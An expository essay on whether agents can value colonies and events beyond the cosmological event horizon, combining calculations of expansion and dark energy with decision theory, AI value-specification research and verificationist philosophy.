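# Valuing beings and regions beyond the cosmological event horizon

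## Valuing what can no longer be seen or reached

On the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and distant galaxies are permanently losing contact with one another. A spacecraft from here could reach some places from which no message could ever return. Philosophers, cosmologists and theorists of artificial agents have had reason to ask whether anyone can care about what happens in such places, and what caring about it would involve.

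Suppose a ship leaves Earth today, at very nearly the speed of light, for a galaxy 12 billion light years away. (This is a comoving distance, which factors out the expansion of space and so stays roughly constant between galaxies.) The settlers aboard send reports, which reach Earth at first but grow fainter. A little over two thirds of the way there, the ship passes the point beyond which its signals can never reach Earth, because the space in between is expanding too fast. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts that point at about 8.2 billion light years, half the distance that light leaving now could ever cover. The ship still reaches the galaxy and the settlers found a colony, but people on Earth can never observe whether it thrives for a billion years or dies out in its first winter. They can still watch the galaxy's old light through a telescope, with events appearing ever slower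 and redder, but they will never see the ship land.

### Observing and affecting

Calling the colony "out of contact" is imprecise, because contact runs in two directions and can fail in one but not the other.

People on Earth can affect the colony but cannot observe it. They determine whether it exists at all by deciding whether to send the ship. For more than four billion years after the launch, they can also send radio messages that will eventually reach the colony's galaxy, with advice or a warning about a design flaw in the reactor, but no reply will ever reach Earth.

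The opposite case is a galaxy now 30 billion light years away. Astronomers can see it as it was in the universe's first billion years, but nothing anyone does can affect it. According to Ord, we could still affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can observe.

People on Earth will never see what is happening in that same galaxy today, because the light from it will never reach them. Nor can they affect the galaxy, since nothing sent from Earth will ever arrive there. Beyond about 79 billion light years from Earth, even a traveller who left now could never see anything, from any point in its history.

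So these conditions apply to events, not places, and are always relative to an observer. The settlers, for example, can see their own colony. Ord complains that many discussions conflate the limits and treat the edge of the observable universe as if it were the only one. This confusion causes some problems for ethics. A preference about something an agent can neither see nor change gives the agent nothing obvious to do, though such things can bear on a choice less directly. The colony is a harder case because the agent really does decide whether to launch, but gets no feedback on the result.

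### Models, observations and values

Much of the argument about such cases uses terms that decision theorists and AI researchers developed for agents in general. A toy robot can introduce most of them. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, place the robot in a corridor of five cells, where it can move left or right. It picks up a load at one end and drops it off at the other, earning a reward for picking up when empty and for dropping off when loaded. Its sensor distinguishes the loading end, the unloading end, and the space in between, but can't detect whether the robot is carrying anything.

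A **world model** is an agent's description of what exists, how it changes and what the agent will observe. A world model for the robot has ten states (five cells, with or without a load), rules for how each move changes the state, and a rule for which reading each state produces. An **observation** is whatever reaches the agent's senses, here one of the three readings. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) adds the restriction that a world model's internal state must represent something outside that changes, and not only a stage in a calculation.

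A **hidden variable**, or latent variable, is a quantity in the model that the agent does not observe. The load is one, and so is the robot's exact position when it is somewhere in the middle. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) stresses that most of what people believe in is hidden in this sense. Our eyes take in light, and from it we infer trees, atoms and the moods of other people. In one of Wentworth's examples, which is similar to that of the colony, someone hopes that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere, and may never find out.

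A **utility function** scores outcomes by how good they are according to an agent's values. The **expected utility** of an act is the average of those scores, with each outcome weighted by how probable the act makes it:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here o ranges over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of o given act A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees a utility of 5. Leaving it behind has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so one should take it.

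The formula does not limit U to the agent's own experiences. The same encyclopedia entry allows for a parent who would rather die than let a child die, and a parent who acts on that preference will not live to see the outcome.

Two situations are **predictively equivalent** for an observer when they give the same probabilities for everything that observer will ever observe, whatever the observer does. The robot's future readings depend only on where it goes, so being in the middle cell with a load is predictively equivalent to being there without one, even though the reward at the far end will differ. A situation's predictive state is everything it implies about future observations under every course of action. Baisero and Amato prove more generally that a predictive state can be enough to forecast every observation without determining the rewards. The robot can still work out that it is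 loaded by remembering that it visited the loading end. This requires both its memory and a world model that includes the load, and a list of forecasts about sensor readings provides neither.

Whole world models can also be predictively equivalent. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from two agents whose models give every observation the same probability but account for it with different hidden variables. Linford (2026), in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, sets out an example from physics, a theorem that David Malament conjectured in 1977 and J. B. Manchak proved in 2009. For nearly any spacetime that general relativity describes, there is another with the same local properties but a different overall structure, which contains an exact copy of everything that any observer in the original could have seen by any date. Observers in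 the original can therefore never rule out that they live in the other one. Linford admits that the proof builds these spacetimes by cutting and pasting, and that nobody offers them as realistic universes. Still, they show that complete agreement in observations leaves room for large disagreement about what exists.

An **ontological crisis** is the problem an agent faces when its values are stated in terms of a world model that it has replaced. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) begins with an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region at a set temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. The agent then learns quantum physics, and its new model may not contain atoms, so it is unclear what the agent should now want.

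In a smaller example from the same paper, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of another corridor, which it believes has four cells, and then discovers that there are five. This goal is easy to carry over to the new model because the corridor still has a right-hand end. It would be harder if the agent had wanted to stand in the third cell from the left. When de Blanc tried a procedure for translating between the two models, it matched the new middle cell to the old second and third cells with a probability of about one half each.

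### The question

In these terms, the fate of the colony is a hidden variable in the world model of the people at home. Once the ship is past the point of no reply, "thriving" and "dead" are predictively equivalent for anyone who stays on Earth. (Someone who could still board a second ship and go and look is not in that position. After several billion years that galaxy too will be out of reach from Earth, and then the equivalence holds for everybody here, whatever they do.)

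If a utility function takes as its input only what the people at home will observe from then on, or only their predictive state, it has to give the thriving colony and the dead one the same score, because the input is the same in both cases. Such a function cannot express the preference that the colony thrive. There are two possible solutions. Perhaps the preference can still be defined from what some observer will predict or see, if one picks the right observer. Or perhaps it needs a world model that contains more than its predictions, so that the colony's fate counts as a fact in the model even though no observation at home will ever depend on it.

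The most fully developed case for sticking to predictions is Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019). Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, accepts that people can reasonably care about things they don't see. In one example, Alice, who lives in Dominica, gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation and may never see the result, but someone could measure it. Kosoy compares her with a person who values the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster, even though that condition has no effect on how the world behaves. Kosoy proposes valuing only differences that some experiment could detect, at least statistically. It is not obvious which side of that line the colony falls on, because the settlers are people, like those Alice helps, but they soon make as little difference to any experiment on Earth as the monster does.

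Wentworth takes human values to be a function of hidden variables, including ones that nobody will ever determine. This easily accommodates the colony, but a hidden variable may correspond to nothing. A person may want ghosts to be happy, not merely to seem happy, and it is hard to say what would satisfy that wish in a world with no ghosts. Values of this kind are also the ones vulnerable to an ontological crisis. De Blanc notes that an agent that scores only its own observations avoids the crisis, since the range of possible observations stays the same when the theory behind them changes. De Blanc still rejects this approach because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and any signal that reaches the agent is only a proxy for that change.

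### What hangs on it for the launch

Whoever approves the ship has to decide whether to count what happens after the last readable report. Suppose, for illustration, that a thriving colony is worth 100, a failed one is worth −20, the launch reduces the welfare of people at home by 10, and the chance of success is 0.7. The expected utility of launching is then 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−20) − 10 = 54, against 0 for doing nothing. If we leave out everything after the last readable report, the expected utility of launching is −10, and the ship should stay in dock.

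Stranger still, if the colony's fate does not count, there is no reason to spend anything on a ship part that will be needed only after contact ends. A ship whose life support will fail the day after it sends its last report would be as good as a sound one.

If galaxies are spread evenly, about seven in eight of those that a ship could reach at nearly light speed are too far away for it to send a reply when it arrives. Replies can get back only from within half the reachable radius, which encloses an eighth of the volume. The nearer colonies outside our own group of galaxies eventually lose contact too. Ord expects each gravitationally bound group to be cut off from all the others in around 150 billion years, and thinks the most lives could be lived during the isolation that follows. For Ord, one task before then is to set the outposts off in a good direction.

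Eliezer Yudkowsky described a ship of this kind in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) and wrote that whether to send it "could be a very real question at some point". People are already arguing over versions of this question. *1 inter cluster travel would end unawareness* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for research into seeding about ten million galaxy clusters and suggests that the seeds could lie dormant until expansion has isolated them from their neighbours.

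Ord calculates that delaying expansion by a year would lose about one part in five billion of the volume we could reach, so there is no hurry. The delay would be worthwhile if it improved what a civilisation achieved in each galaxy by the same proportion. However, this comparison counts what happens in galaxies from which we will never receive a signal, and it is disputed whether an agent's values can count that.

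## How accelerating expansion puts regions out of contact

Calculating how far light can travel while space expands gives the farthest galaxy a ship can reach, the farthest galaxy anyone will ever see, and the point at which settlers' reports stop reaching home.

### How far light can get

Cosmologists describe the expansion with the **scale factor**, a(t), which is the size of space at time t relative to its size today. It equals 1 now and was close to 0 just after the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago. When it reaches 2, distant galaxies will be twice as far apart as they are now. Galaxies that gravity holds together, such as the Milky Way and its neighbours, do not spread out.

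Light passes nearby objects at the same speed, c, whatever the expansion is doing. In a short time dt it crosses an actual distance of c dt. Dividing by the scale factor turns this into comoving distance, and adding up the pieces gives

comoving distance covered = ∫ c dt / a(t)

As space expands, light covers less comoving distance each year. It covered two comoving light years per year when space was half its present size, and will cover half of one per year when space is twice its present size. Because light covered comoving distance faster in the past, light from the Big Bang has covered 46.4 billion comoving light years in only 13.8 billion years. According to Ord, it covered 19.3 billion of them in the first billion years, when space was small.

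Whether light can eventually reach every galaxy depends on how fast a(t) grows. In a universe containing only matter, gravity slows the expansion and a(t) grows as t^(2/3). The integral then grows as t^(1/3). Light has to travel for eight times as long to double its distance, but that distance grows without limit, so light eventually reaches every galaxy.

Suppose instead that space doubles in size every 12 billion years, as Ord expects in the far future. In each 12-billion-year stretch, light covers half the comoving distance it covered in the previous one. The distances shrink like 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so their sum never exceeds a fixed limit. If space doubled at exactly this rate from today onwards, the limit would be 17.3 billion light years. Space is growing at a slightly higher rate now than it will later, so the full calculation gives 16.5 billion.

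More generally, if a(t) grows as t^p, the integral has a finite limit only when p is greater than 1. The expansion also accelerates only when p is greater than 1, which is why acceleration and loss of contact occur together.

A ray of light that fails to reach a galaxy keeps travelling at speed c past whatever is near it forever, but the remaining distance to the galaxy grows too fast for the light to cross.

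The affectable universe therefore has a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Light travelling toward us faces the same expansion, so nobody here will ever see an event that happens today beyond that distance. This boundary is the cosmological event horizon. Long before anyone measured the acceleration, physicists knew that a cosmological constant, a form of energy whose density stays fixed as space grows, would produce such a horizon. Ćirković's *Forecast for the Next Eon* cites a 1956 paper by Rindler among those that noted this.

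People often confuse the event horizon with the Hubble radius, the distance beyond which galaxies recede from us faster than light. The Hubble radius is currently 14.4 billion light years. Ord points out that light leaving Earth can still reach some galaxies beyond it, because the expansion carries the light away from us too, and the light recedes from Earth faster the farther out it gets.

### What can be seen and what can be reached

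Take a ray of light that left a distant point at the Big Bang and passes Earth today. It has covered 46.4 billion comoving light years so far, and this is the radius of the observable universe. It will cover another 16.5 billion after it has gone by. Together these make up the whole distance that any light can ever cover:

∫ (Big Bang to now) + ∫ (now to the infinite future) = 46.4 + 16.5 = 62.9 billion light years

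The observable radius and the affectable radius add up to a fixed total. At present, the observable radius grows by one light year each year and the affectable radius shrinks by the same amount. The two were equal when the universe was about 4.1 billion years old. Before then, a civilisation could have reached some galaxies that it could not yet see.

An observer who stays on Earth forever will eventually see out to 62.9 billion light years. Someone who travels can see farther in the direction of travel. Going to the Virgo cluster, 50 million light years away, would eventually bring into view about 2.5 billion galaxies that are never visible from Earth. A traveller who leaves now and heads for the edge of the affectable universe would eventually see out to 79.4 billion light years from Earth in that direction, which is the 16.5 billion light years to the edge plus the 62.9 billion visible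 beyond it. No single traveller could see that far in every direction.

| Distance today (billion light years) | Can we affect it from now on? | Can we observe it from Earth? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8.2 | Yes | Yes, including the results of a ship sent now |
| 8.2 to 16.5 | Yes | Partly: its past and present, but not what a ship sent now does on arrival |
| 16.5 to 46.4 | No | Its past only |
| 46.4 to 62.9 | No | Not yet, but its early history will come into view |
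| 62.9 to 79.4 | No | Never, though a traveller could see some of its early history |
| Beyond 79.4 | No | Never, and no traveller from here could either |

The colony belongs in the second row because everything the ship causes there happens in the part of the galaxy's history that Earth never sees.

### The ship's last message

A ship that left Earth now at almost the speed of light could travel at most 16.5 billion comoving light years, however long it flew. By the time it had gone 12 billion, light could cover only another 4.5 billion, so a radio message sent home from there would never get closer to Earth than 7.5 billion light years. Relay stations would not help, because a relayed message still travels no faster than light.

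A message can get back to Earth only if the outward and return trips total less than 16.5 billion light years, so the ship can send its last report from about 8.2 billion light years away. One can also picture the event horizon around Earth shrinking as the ship flies out. When the ship has covered x billion light years, the horizon has shrunk to 16.5 − x billion light years, and the two meet halfway.

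Ord's formula for a(t) also gives the dates. The ship crosses the horizon about 12 billion years from now and arrives about 22 billion years from now, when space will be nearly four times its present size. The last 3.8 billion light years take it almost as long as the first 8.2 billion did. The same formula shows what happens to the reports:

| Ship's distance when it sends the report (billion light years) | Sent (billion years from now) | Received on Earth (billion years from now) | Stretching by expansion |
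|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 11 | 1.5 times |
| 7 | 9.4 | 32 | 4 times |
| 8 | 11.3 | 60 | 17 times |
| Beyond 8.2 | After 12 | Never | |
| 12 (arrival) | 22 | Never | |

The factor in the last column applies to both wavelengths and durations. A message that takes the crew an hour to send from 8 billion light years away would take at least 17 hours to receive, at wavelengths at least 17 times as long. The ship's own speed would stretch the signal much more. People at home would therefore see the ship slow and fade as it neared the crossing, but would never see it vanish.

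The destination galaxy leaves Earth's affectable universe about 5 billion years from now, and observers on Earth will never see anything that happens there after that date. They will therefore never see the ship arrive, some 17 billion years later. The limit is symmetrical, so the settlers will never see anything that happens on Earth more than about 5 billion years from now.

In practice, the image of other groups of galaxies will not last forever. Ord cites an estimate that after about 2 trillion years, the expansion will have stretched even their gamma rays to wavelengths longer than the eventually observable universe, so no instrument could detect them.

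The crew notice nothing when they cross. There is no surface at 8.2 billion light years, and no measurement on board could reveal that the ship had passed one. What changes is a fact about the future, namely whether light emitted from here, now, will ever meet Earth, and that depends on how space expands over all the time to come. Ord compares the horizon to an inside-out black hole, with the difference that every observer is at the centre of one. A second ship travelling alongside would be well inside the first ship's horizon while both were outside Earth's. The settlers will have a horizon of their own, 4.5 billion comoving light years in radius on the day they land, with something like 400 million galaxies inside it. From their point of view, it is Earth that has gone out of contact. (Whether this makes the far side any less real is a separate question.)

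A slower ship can reach less of the universe, but it can send messages home from a larger share of the volume it reaches. A ship that averages half the speed of light can travel 8.2 billion light years away and send messages home from the first 5.5 billion. Its messages can therefore get home from about 30% of the volume it can reach, compared with an eighth for a ship at nearly light speed. At a tenth of light speed, the share rises to about three quarters, but the ship can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as one at nearly light speed. Holding a steady speed takes repeated thrust, because the expansion of space slows down anything that coasts.

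### How quickly the reachable universe shrinks

Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, with about 2 billion of them inside the return distance. The count is uncertain because astronomers may have missed many faint galaxies. On average, about three galaxies a year move out of reach, though in reality whole groups or clusters cross the horizon together.

A delay of 50 million years would put about 1% of the galaxies now reachable out of reach, a delay of a billion years about 20%, and a delay of 10 billion years about 80%. Most of the travelling would therefore take place while the universe still looks much as it does now. Ships at nearly light speed could get to half of all reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and to 99% of them within 100 billion.

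Accelerating expansion will eventually isolate each group of galaxies from the rest. Ord estimates that this will happen in about 150 billion years, which falls between earlier estimates of 100 and 175 billion years for our own Local Group of 55 galaxies. By then space will have grown nearly 3,000-fold, and light setting out then will be able to travel only about 6 million comoving light years. Ord calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. Slower travellers are cut off sooner, and ships limited to 2% of light speed will be isolated in about 80 billion years.

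Neighbouring groups will lose contact much more gradually than the colony in the example. Ord expects they could exchange messages and replies hundreds of times before the last one gets through. Each isolated group will sit at the centre of a sphere with a radius of 17.3 billion light years, measured in actual rather than comoving distance, and nothing that drifts out of it can ever return.

### Whether the separation is permanent

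These figures assume that the expansion keeps accelerating forever. Whether it does depends on dark energy, the unknown component that makes up about 70% of the universe's energy and drives the acceleration. Cosmologists describe it with **w**, its pressure divided by its energy density. Ordinary matter has w = 0 and thins out as space grows. The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, takes dark energy to be a cosmological constant (the Λ in its name), which has w = −1 and a density that never changes.

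If a single component with a constant w greater than −1 dominates the universe, the scale factor grows as t^p with

p = 2 / (3(1 + w))

For matter, p is 2/3. At w = −1/3, p is 1, the borderline case from the first part of the calculation. As w approaches −1, p grows without limit and the expansion becomes close to exponential. So there is still a horizon if w stays between −1 and −1/3, though the details change. If w settles above −1/3, the integral has no finite limit, so light can reach any galaxy and there is no event horizon. If w stays below −1, the expansion becomes so fast that it eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, which is known as the Big Rip.

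When Ord wrote in 2021, the measured values of w were within about 10% of −1, far from −1/3. Cosmologists had mostly calculated these values by assuming that w is constant. Since 2024, several groups have reported signs that w is changing.

### Signs that dark energy is changing

The evidence comes from comparing distances measured in different ways. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies and uses a characteristic spacing in their distribution, left over from the early universe, as a ruler. Type Ia supernovae are exploding stars of known brightness, so their distance can be worked out from how bright they appear. The cosmic microwave background, the oldest light there is, is used to determine what the universe contained at the start. ΛCDM fits each of these data sets well, but needs a different matter density for each. Lahav and Shah (2026)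 note in *ΛCDM in a courtroom* that DESI's distances to far-off galaxies are about 2% shorter than expected from the microwave background, while the distances to nearby supernovae are about 2% longer.

To reconcile them, researchers let w vary along a straight line as space grows:

w(a) = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

Here w₀ is today's value and w_a sets how much it has changed. In the best fits, w₀ is about −0.8 and w_a about −0.7. With these values, dark energy is still accelerating the expansion, but its push is weakening.

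In 2025, the DESI team's second batch of data, from 14 million galaxies, favored changing dark energy, but how strongly depended heavily on which supernovae the team included. The preference was 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2σ for the three main collections. The σ figure measures how surprising the data would be if dark energy were constant. Physicists usually wait for 5σ before they announce a discovery, and 3.2σ corresponds to odds of roughly one in 700. Teams have since recalibrated the supernovae and corrected the masses of the galaxies they exploded in. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three figures are now 3.2, 3.4 and 3.2σ, so the collections nearly agree. The paper also reports 3.3σ for a merger of two of the collections, which at 2,884 supernovae is the largest set so far. Most of those supernovae were already in the earlier analyses, so this result is not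 an independent confirmation.

A better check is to leave the supernovae out. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, did this with the full six years of the Dark Energy Survey, which also measured how the gravity of foreground matter distorts the images of distant galaxies. Combining all their data with DESI and the microwave background, they found a 3.0σ effect. Without supernovae it was 2.6σ, and removing other kinds of data instead gave between 2.3 and 3.2σ. The survey's data alone gave 2.2σ. The best fit always had w₀ above −1 and w_a negative, so no single kind of measurement is producing the effect. However, none of the combinations comes near 5σ, and *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which adds new data from the South Pole Telescope, finds less than 3σ with two of the three supernova collections.

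Cosmologists disagree about this result. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026), Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, says she is "very convinced about the result". Lahav and Shah, who belong to both the DESI and Dark Energy Survey collaborations, consider it "Not Proven". They note that 3.2σ corresponds to odds of only about five to one when the models are compared by how probable each is given the data. Other discrepancies of two or three σ in cosmology have disappeared with better data.

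They also argue for constancy on theoretical grounds. The fitted line implies that w was below −1 in the past, so that dark energy grew denser before it began to thin out, and the simplest theories of a changing dark energy do not allow this. ΛCDM would also become the better fit again if the first stars and galaxies scattered somewhat more of the microwave background than the Planck satellite's data suggest. But keeping ΛCDM requires the three types of neutrino to have a combined mass below 0.048 electronvolts, whereas laboratory experiments put the minimum at 0.058.

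The most radical dissent comes from C. Chung, J. Son and their coauthors, who argued in two 2025 papers that a supernova's brightness depends on the age of the star that exploded, and that correcting for this leaves signs that the universe is not accelerating even now. Lahav and Shah reply that detailed analyses of the data do not support such a large effect. By June 2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) had reported astronomers' relief that the finding of acceleration had held up.

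DESI has finished its planned map, according to UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*, and researchers are now analysing it. The European space telescope Euclid released its first large set of images and spectra in November 2026, but it has no result on dark energy yet because the products needed for cosmology are scheduled for June 2027 (Aussel 2026, *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*). *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) projects that DESI and the microwave background alone would reach only 3.9σ, even with an extended survey. The rest would have to come from supernovae, and the Rubin Observatory in Chile should find about a hundred times as many as all previous searches combined. Lahav and Shah think that would probably be enough for 5σ if the best-fit values stay where they are, but they call this "a big if".

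### What would happen to the ship

Lahav and Shah also work out a future in which the fitted line continues, with w₀ = −0.75 and w_a = −0.85. The universe still expands for ever, but in about 6 billion years the pull of matter becomes dominant again, and the expansion slows from then on. In the long run a(t) grows as t^(2/3), so the integral increases without limit and there is no event horizon.

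With the same numbers, the ship arrives a little sooner, after about 19 billion years, and its report from the new colony reaches Earth a little under 60 billion years from now. The ship would never pass a point of no return. The era of isolation would never begin either, and a ship could in principle reach any galaxy, although Ord suspects that most of the matter in the farthest ones would have decayed before it arrived.

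The straight line summarises how dark energy has behaved so far, but it is not a reliable forecast, since continuing it far enough gives absurdly large values of w. Dark energy could weaken for a while and then level off at some small positive density, in which case there would still be a horizon, but a more distant one. It could also fade so far, in a universe with the right curvature, that everything collapsed again, a possibility Schilling calls remote and Lahav and Shah say the data do not favour. A 5σ detection of change would refute the cosmological constant but would not settle which of these futures is ours, because whether there is a horizon depends on a(t) over infinite time, and every measurement covers only the past.

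A thriving colony and a dead one are predictively equivalent for people who stay on Earth if there is a horizon and the colony ship has crossed it. But someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that dark energy will fade away for good should also allow roughly a one-in-ten chance that news from the colony could eventually arrive. For that person, the two fates imply slightly different future observations. A utility function defined only over observations on Earth could then give the colony some weight, but that weight would change with each new estimate of dark energy's equation of state, w, which has nothing to do with how the settlers are doing.

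## Reasons to believe that anything exists beyond the horizon

If nobody on Earth can ever observe how the colony is doing, what is someone on Earth claiming by saying that it thrives? The logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, used this kind of question to test every statement. Moritz Schlick held in *Meaning and verification* (1936) that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. On this view, if people cannot describe any way to find out whether a sentence is true, they say nothing by uttering it.

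### What the positivists counted as verifiable

Statements about the colony pass this test, because Schlick required only that a method of verification be logically possible. He called something empirically possible if it is compatible with the laws of nature, and logically possible if we can describe it without contradicting our own definitions. One example in his *Unanswerable Questions* (1935) is whether a piece of silver shaped like a fish lies on the far side of the moon. Schlick was sure that nobody would ever go there to look, but the question made sense because anyone could describe the trip.

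Even a law of nature that ruled out the trip would not matter, so long as we could say how the law would have to differ. One of Schlick's examples is a test that would work only if light travelled faster than it does. People at home would need the same thing to hear from the colony. Schlick also considered whether the stars would keep moving as they do if every mind disappeared. No one could check this, but we have good evidence that they would, because their motions have never depended on what happens to people.

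A. J. Ayer, who made positivism famous in English with *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), used the example of mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could yet take anyone there, but Ayer knew which observations would show whether the mountains existed. He could think of no such observations for metaphysical claims about "the Absolute". According to the anthology notes in *Logical Positivism*, Ayer rejected the demand for conclusive verification and asked only that some possible experience be relevant to whether a statement is true. Statements about the colony also meet this condition, since anyone on Earth could have boarded the ship.

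To exclude statements about the colony, the test would have to count a statement as meaningful to an observer only if the laws of nature allow that observer to check it. Schlick refused to make the test this strict because meaning would then come in degrees and depend on discoveries in physics. The stricter test would also, oddly, make "The settlers are alive" meaningful on Earth until the ship passed the point of no reply and meaningless afterwards. If dark energy turned out to be fading, the statement would have been meaningful all along.

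Ayer eventually gave up most of the book. Asked in 1979 about its defects, he answered that "nearly all of it was false", a verdict that *Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (2010) considers too harsh. But a more modest challenge remains, and it doesn't depend on any theory of meaning. If we grant that "the colony thrives" makes sense, what reason does anyone at home have to believe it, or even to believe that the galaxy is still there?

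### The photon that never comes back

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a photon sent into one of the great voids between superclusters of galaxies. The expansion of space eventually puts it permanently out of contact, and even aliens who caught it could not get back to tell us. Yudkowsky thinks it would be silly to conclude that the photon then stops existing. Its disappearance would violate the conservation of energy, and the timing would depend on our location. But if we can believe in a photon that we can never detect, it is less clear why we can't believe in any other undetectable thing we like.

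Yudkowsky replies that the evidence supports general laws, which we can test in many places, and that those laws imply the photon's survival. We don't need a separate belief about the photon, because whatever probability we give the laws also applies to what they imply. Yudkowsky calls this belief in the implied invisible. Believing that the photon has hit a speck of dust would instead be belief in the additional invisible, because the laws don't imply the speck and nothing else supports it. Yudkowsky would leave such things at the probability they had before any evidence, and doubts that we should ever bother to hold beliefs about them.

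Yudkowsky argues that believing in billions of unobservable galaxies doesn't violate Occam's razor, because simplicity should be measured by the length of the laws, not by how much they apply to. In Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, each hypothesis is a computer program that generates observations. A program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves it. A program that already describes how matter behaves in one galaxy needs more memory to run a billion more, but no more code. It would need more code to make matter vanish at our horizon, which would lower its prior weight.

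It is hard to say how many more bits the vanishing law needs. It has to specify whose horizon it applies to, and picking out the Milky Way from the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe takes about 34 bits. That alone would make the hypothesis about 17 billion times less likely. However, as one reader of the essay pointed out, any program that predicts our observations has to specify where in the universe we are. The vanishing law could reuse that location, and would then need only a few extra bits for an instruction to delete whatever can no longer affect it. The exact number depends on the programming language, and physics doesn't determine which language to use.

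Another reader worried that, if we ignore how much memory a program uses, the argument might also require us to believe that every possible universe exists. A very short program can run all possible programs, a little of each at a time, and its output will eventually include everything we see. One answer is that we can't predict anything with this program until we specify which of those universes is ours, and that takes about as many bits as writing down our own laws. The short program therefore saves few bits, if any, though the measure doesn't clearly count against all those universes either.

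### A prior that no data can check

Let L be the known laws, and let V be the same laws with the addition that everything vanishes when it crosses our horizon. Both give the same probability to anything that people on Earth will ever observe. For any evidence E gathered here, Bayes' theorem then gives

P(L | E) / P(V | E) = [P(E | L) / P(E | V)] × [P(L) / P(V)] = P(L) / P(V)

All the evidence leaves the ratio unchanged, so the argument needs a prior, and no observation made on Earth could correct a bad one. Yudkowsky considered describing the argument as an appeal to priors, but decided it was more accurate to say that we believe the laws and accept what follows from them. This still requires a prior, because all our evidence for L is equally evidence for V.

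The prior can be defended as an application of our general preference for laws without arbitrary exceptions, rather than a special assumption about horizons. The same preference leads us to reject many hypotheses that resemble V, such as that the moon's far side vanished whenever it was out of sight. The preference has done well wherever someone could later check, as when spacecraft photographed the far side. Anyone who abandons it at the horizon should explain why it fails there, at a place where the ship's crew would notice nothing. Still, this track record comes entirely from cases that someone could check, and extending it to cases that nobody can check is itself an induction.

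Some readers of the essay were not persuaded. One wrote that believing in a daughter who had gone beyond the horizon would add no predictive power, that such examples appeal to our emotions, and that the same reasoning would support belief in an afterlife. This reader is right that wanting the daughter to be alive is no evidence that she is. The objection is less convincing as a reason to have no opinion on whether she is alive, because whoever approves the colony ship has to act on one.

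In the launch example from the first section, the colony's prospects are worth 64 and the launch makes people at home worse off by 10. If q is the probability that things go on existing after they cross the horizon, the expected utility of launching is 64q − 10, which is positive whenever q is above about 0.16. So if the colony's fate counts at all, only someone at least 84% sure that the settlers will cease to exist should keep the ship at home.

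A reader raised a subtler objection, arguing that existence is a relation between things that can interact. On this view, the photon stops existing relative to Yudkowsky but does not vanish outright. This avoids the arbitrary extra law, but it settles little about the colony, because the settlers still exist relative to one another and people at home can still wonder whether they are happy.

### Tracing causes

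Later, in *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky proposed a test of meaning that does not mention observation. Under this test, a statement can be true or false of our universe if it is about things we could find by following chains of cause and effect from ourselves, forwards or backwards. Statements about the ship pass because people at home saw the shipyard that produced it, even though they will not see the ship cross the horizon. The test also allows uncheckable statements to be false. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the claim that particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake on March 22nd, 2003.

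The test also covers things much farther away than the colony. To find a galaxy 80 billion light years away, we could trace back to an early event about halfway between us, whose light could have reached both places by now, and then forward to the galaxy. One step back and one forward will get us to anything within about 93 billion light years, which is twice the radius of the observable universe. For anything farther, we would presumably have to repeat these steps through galaxies in between. The test would exclude only things with no causal connection to us at all.

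Some readers complained that Yudkowsky elsewhere treats causation as a tool for reasoners with limited knowledge, which makes it a strange thing for a universe to consist of. A more serious limitation is that the test shows only whether the statement about the colony is meaningful. To know that the ship went on to found a colony, we have to assume that ships continue to exist where we cannot see them. Yudkowsky bases this assumption on observations of the general law in other cases, which is the same induction as before.

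### Universes that nobody inside could tell apart

Philosophers of physics have studied the limits of that induction. In 1977 Clark Glymour asked when two spacetimes would look the same to everyone in them. Malament explains Glymour's criterion in *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-times* (1977): whatever an observer could see over an eternal life in either spacetime, some observer could see in the other.

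Malament's simplest example uses de Sitter space, a universe with a cosmological constant and no matter, which is roughly what ours will become if dark energy stays constant. Malament reduces space to one dimension, a circle. Because space expands, no observer ever sees a stretch longer than the circumference, so everyone's view would stay the same if we cut the circle open and replaced it with an endless line. Malament then builds other universes by laying two types of region, A and B, side by side in various orders. No observer can see more than two neighbouring regions, so two universes can differ in their overall order without anyone in either being able to tell.

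Norton (2009), in *Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, uses the same circle to show that observations can fail to determine how much exists. Instead of unrolling the circle completely, we can make it two, three or even 27 times as long, so that an observer's entire surroundings occur that many times. No observation could rule out the extra copies.

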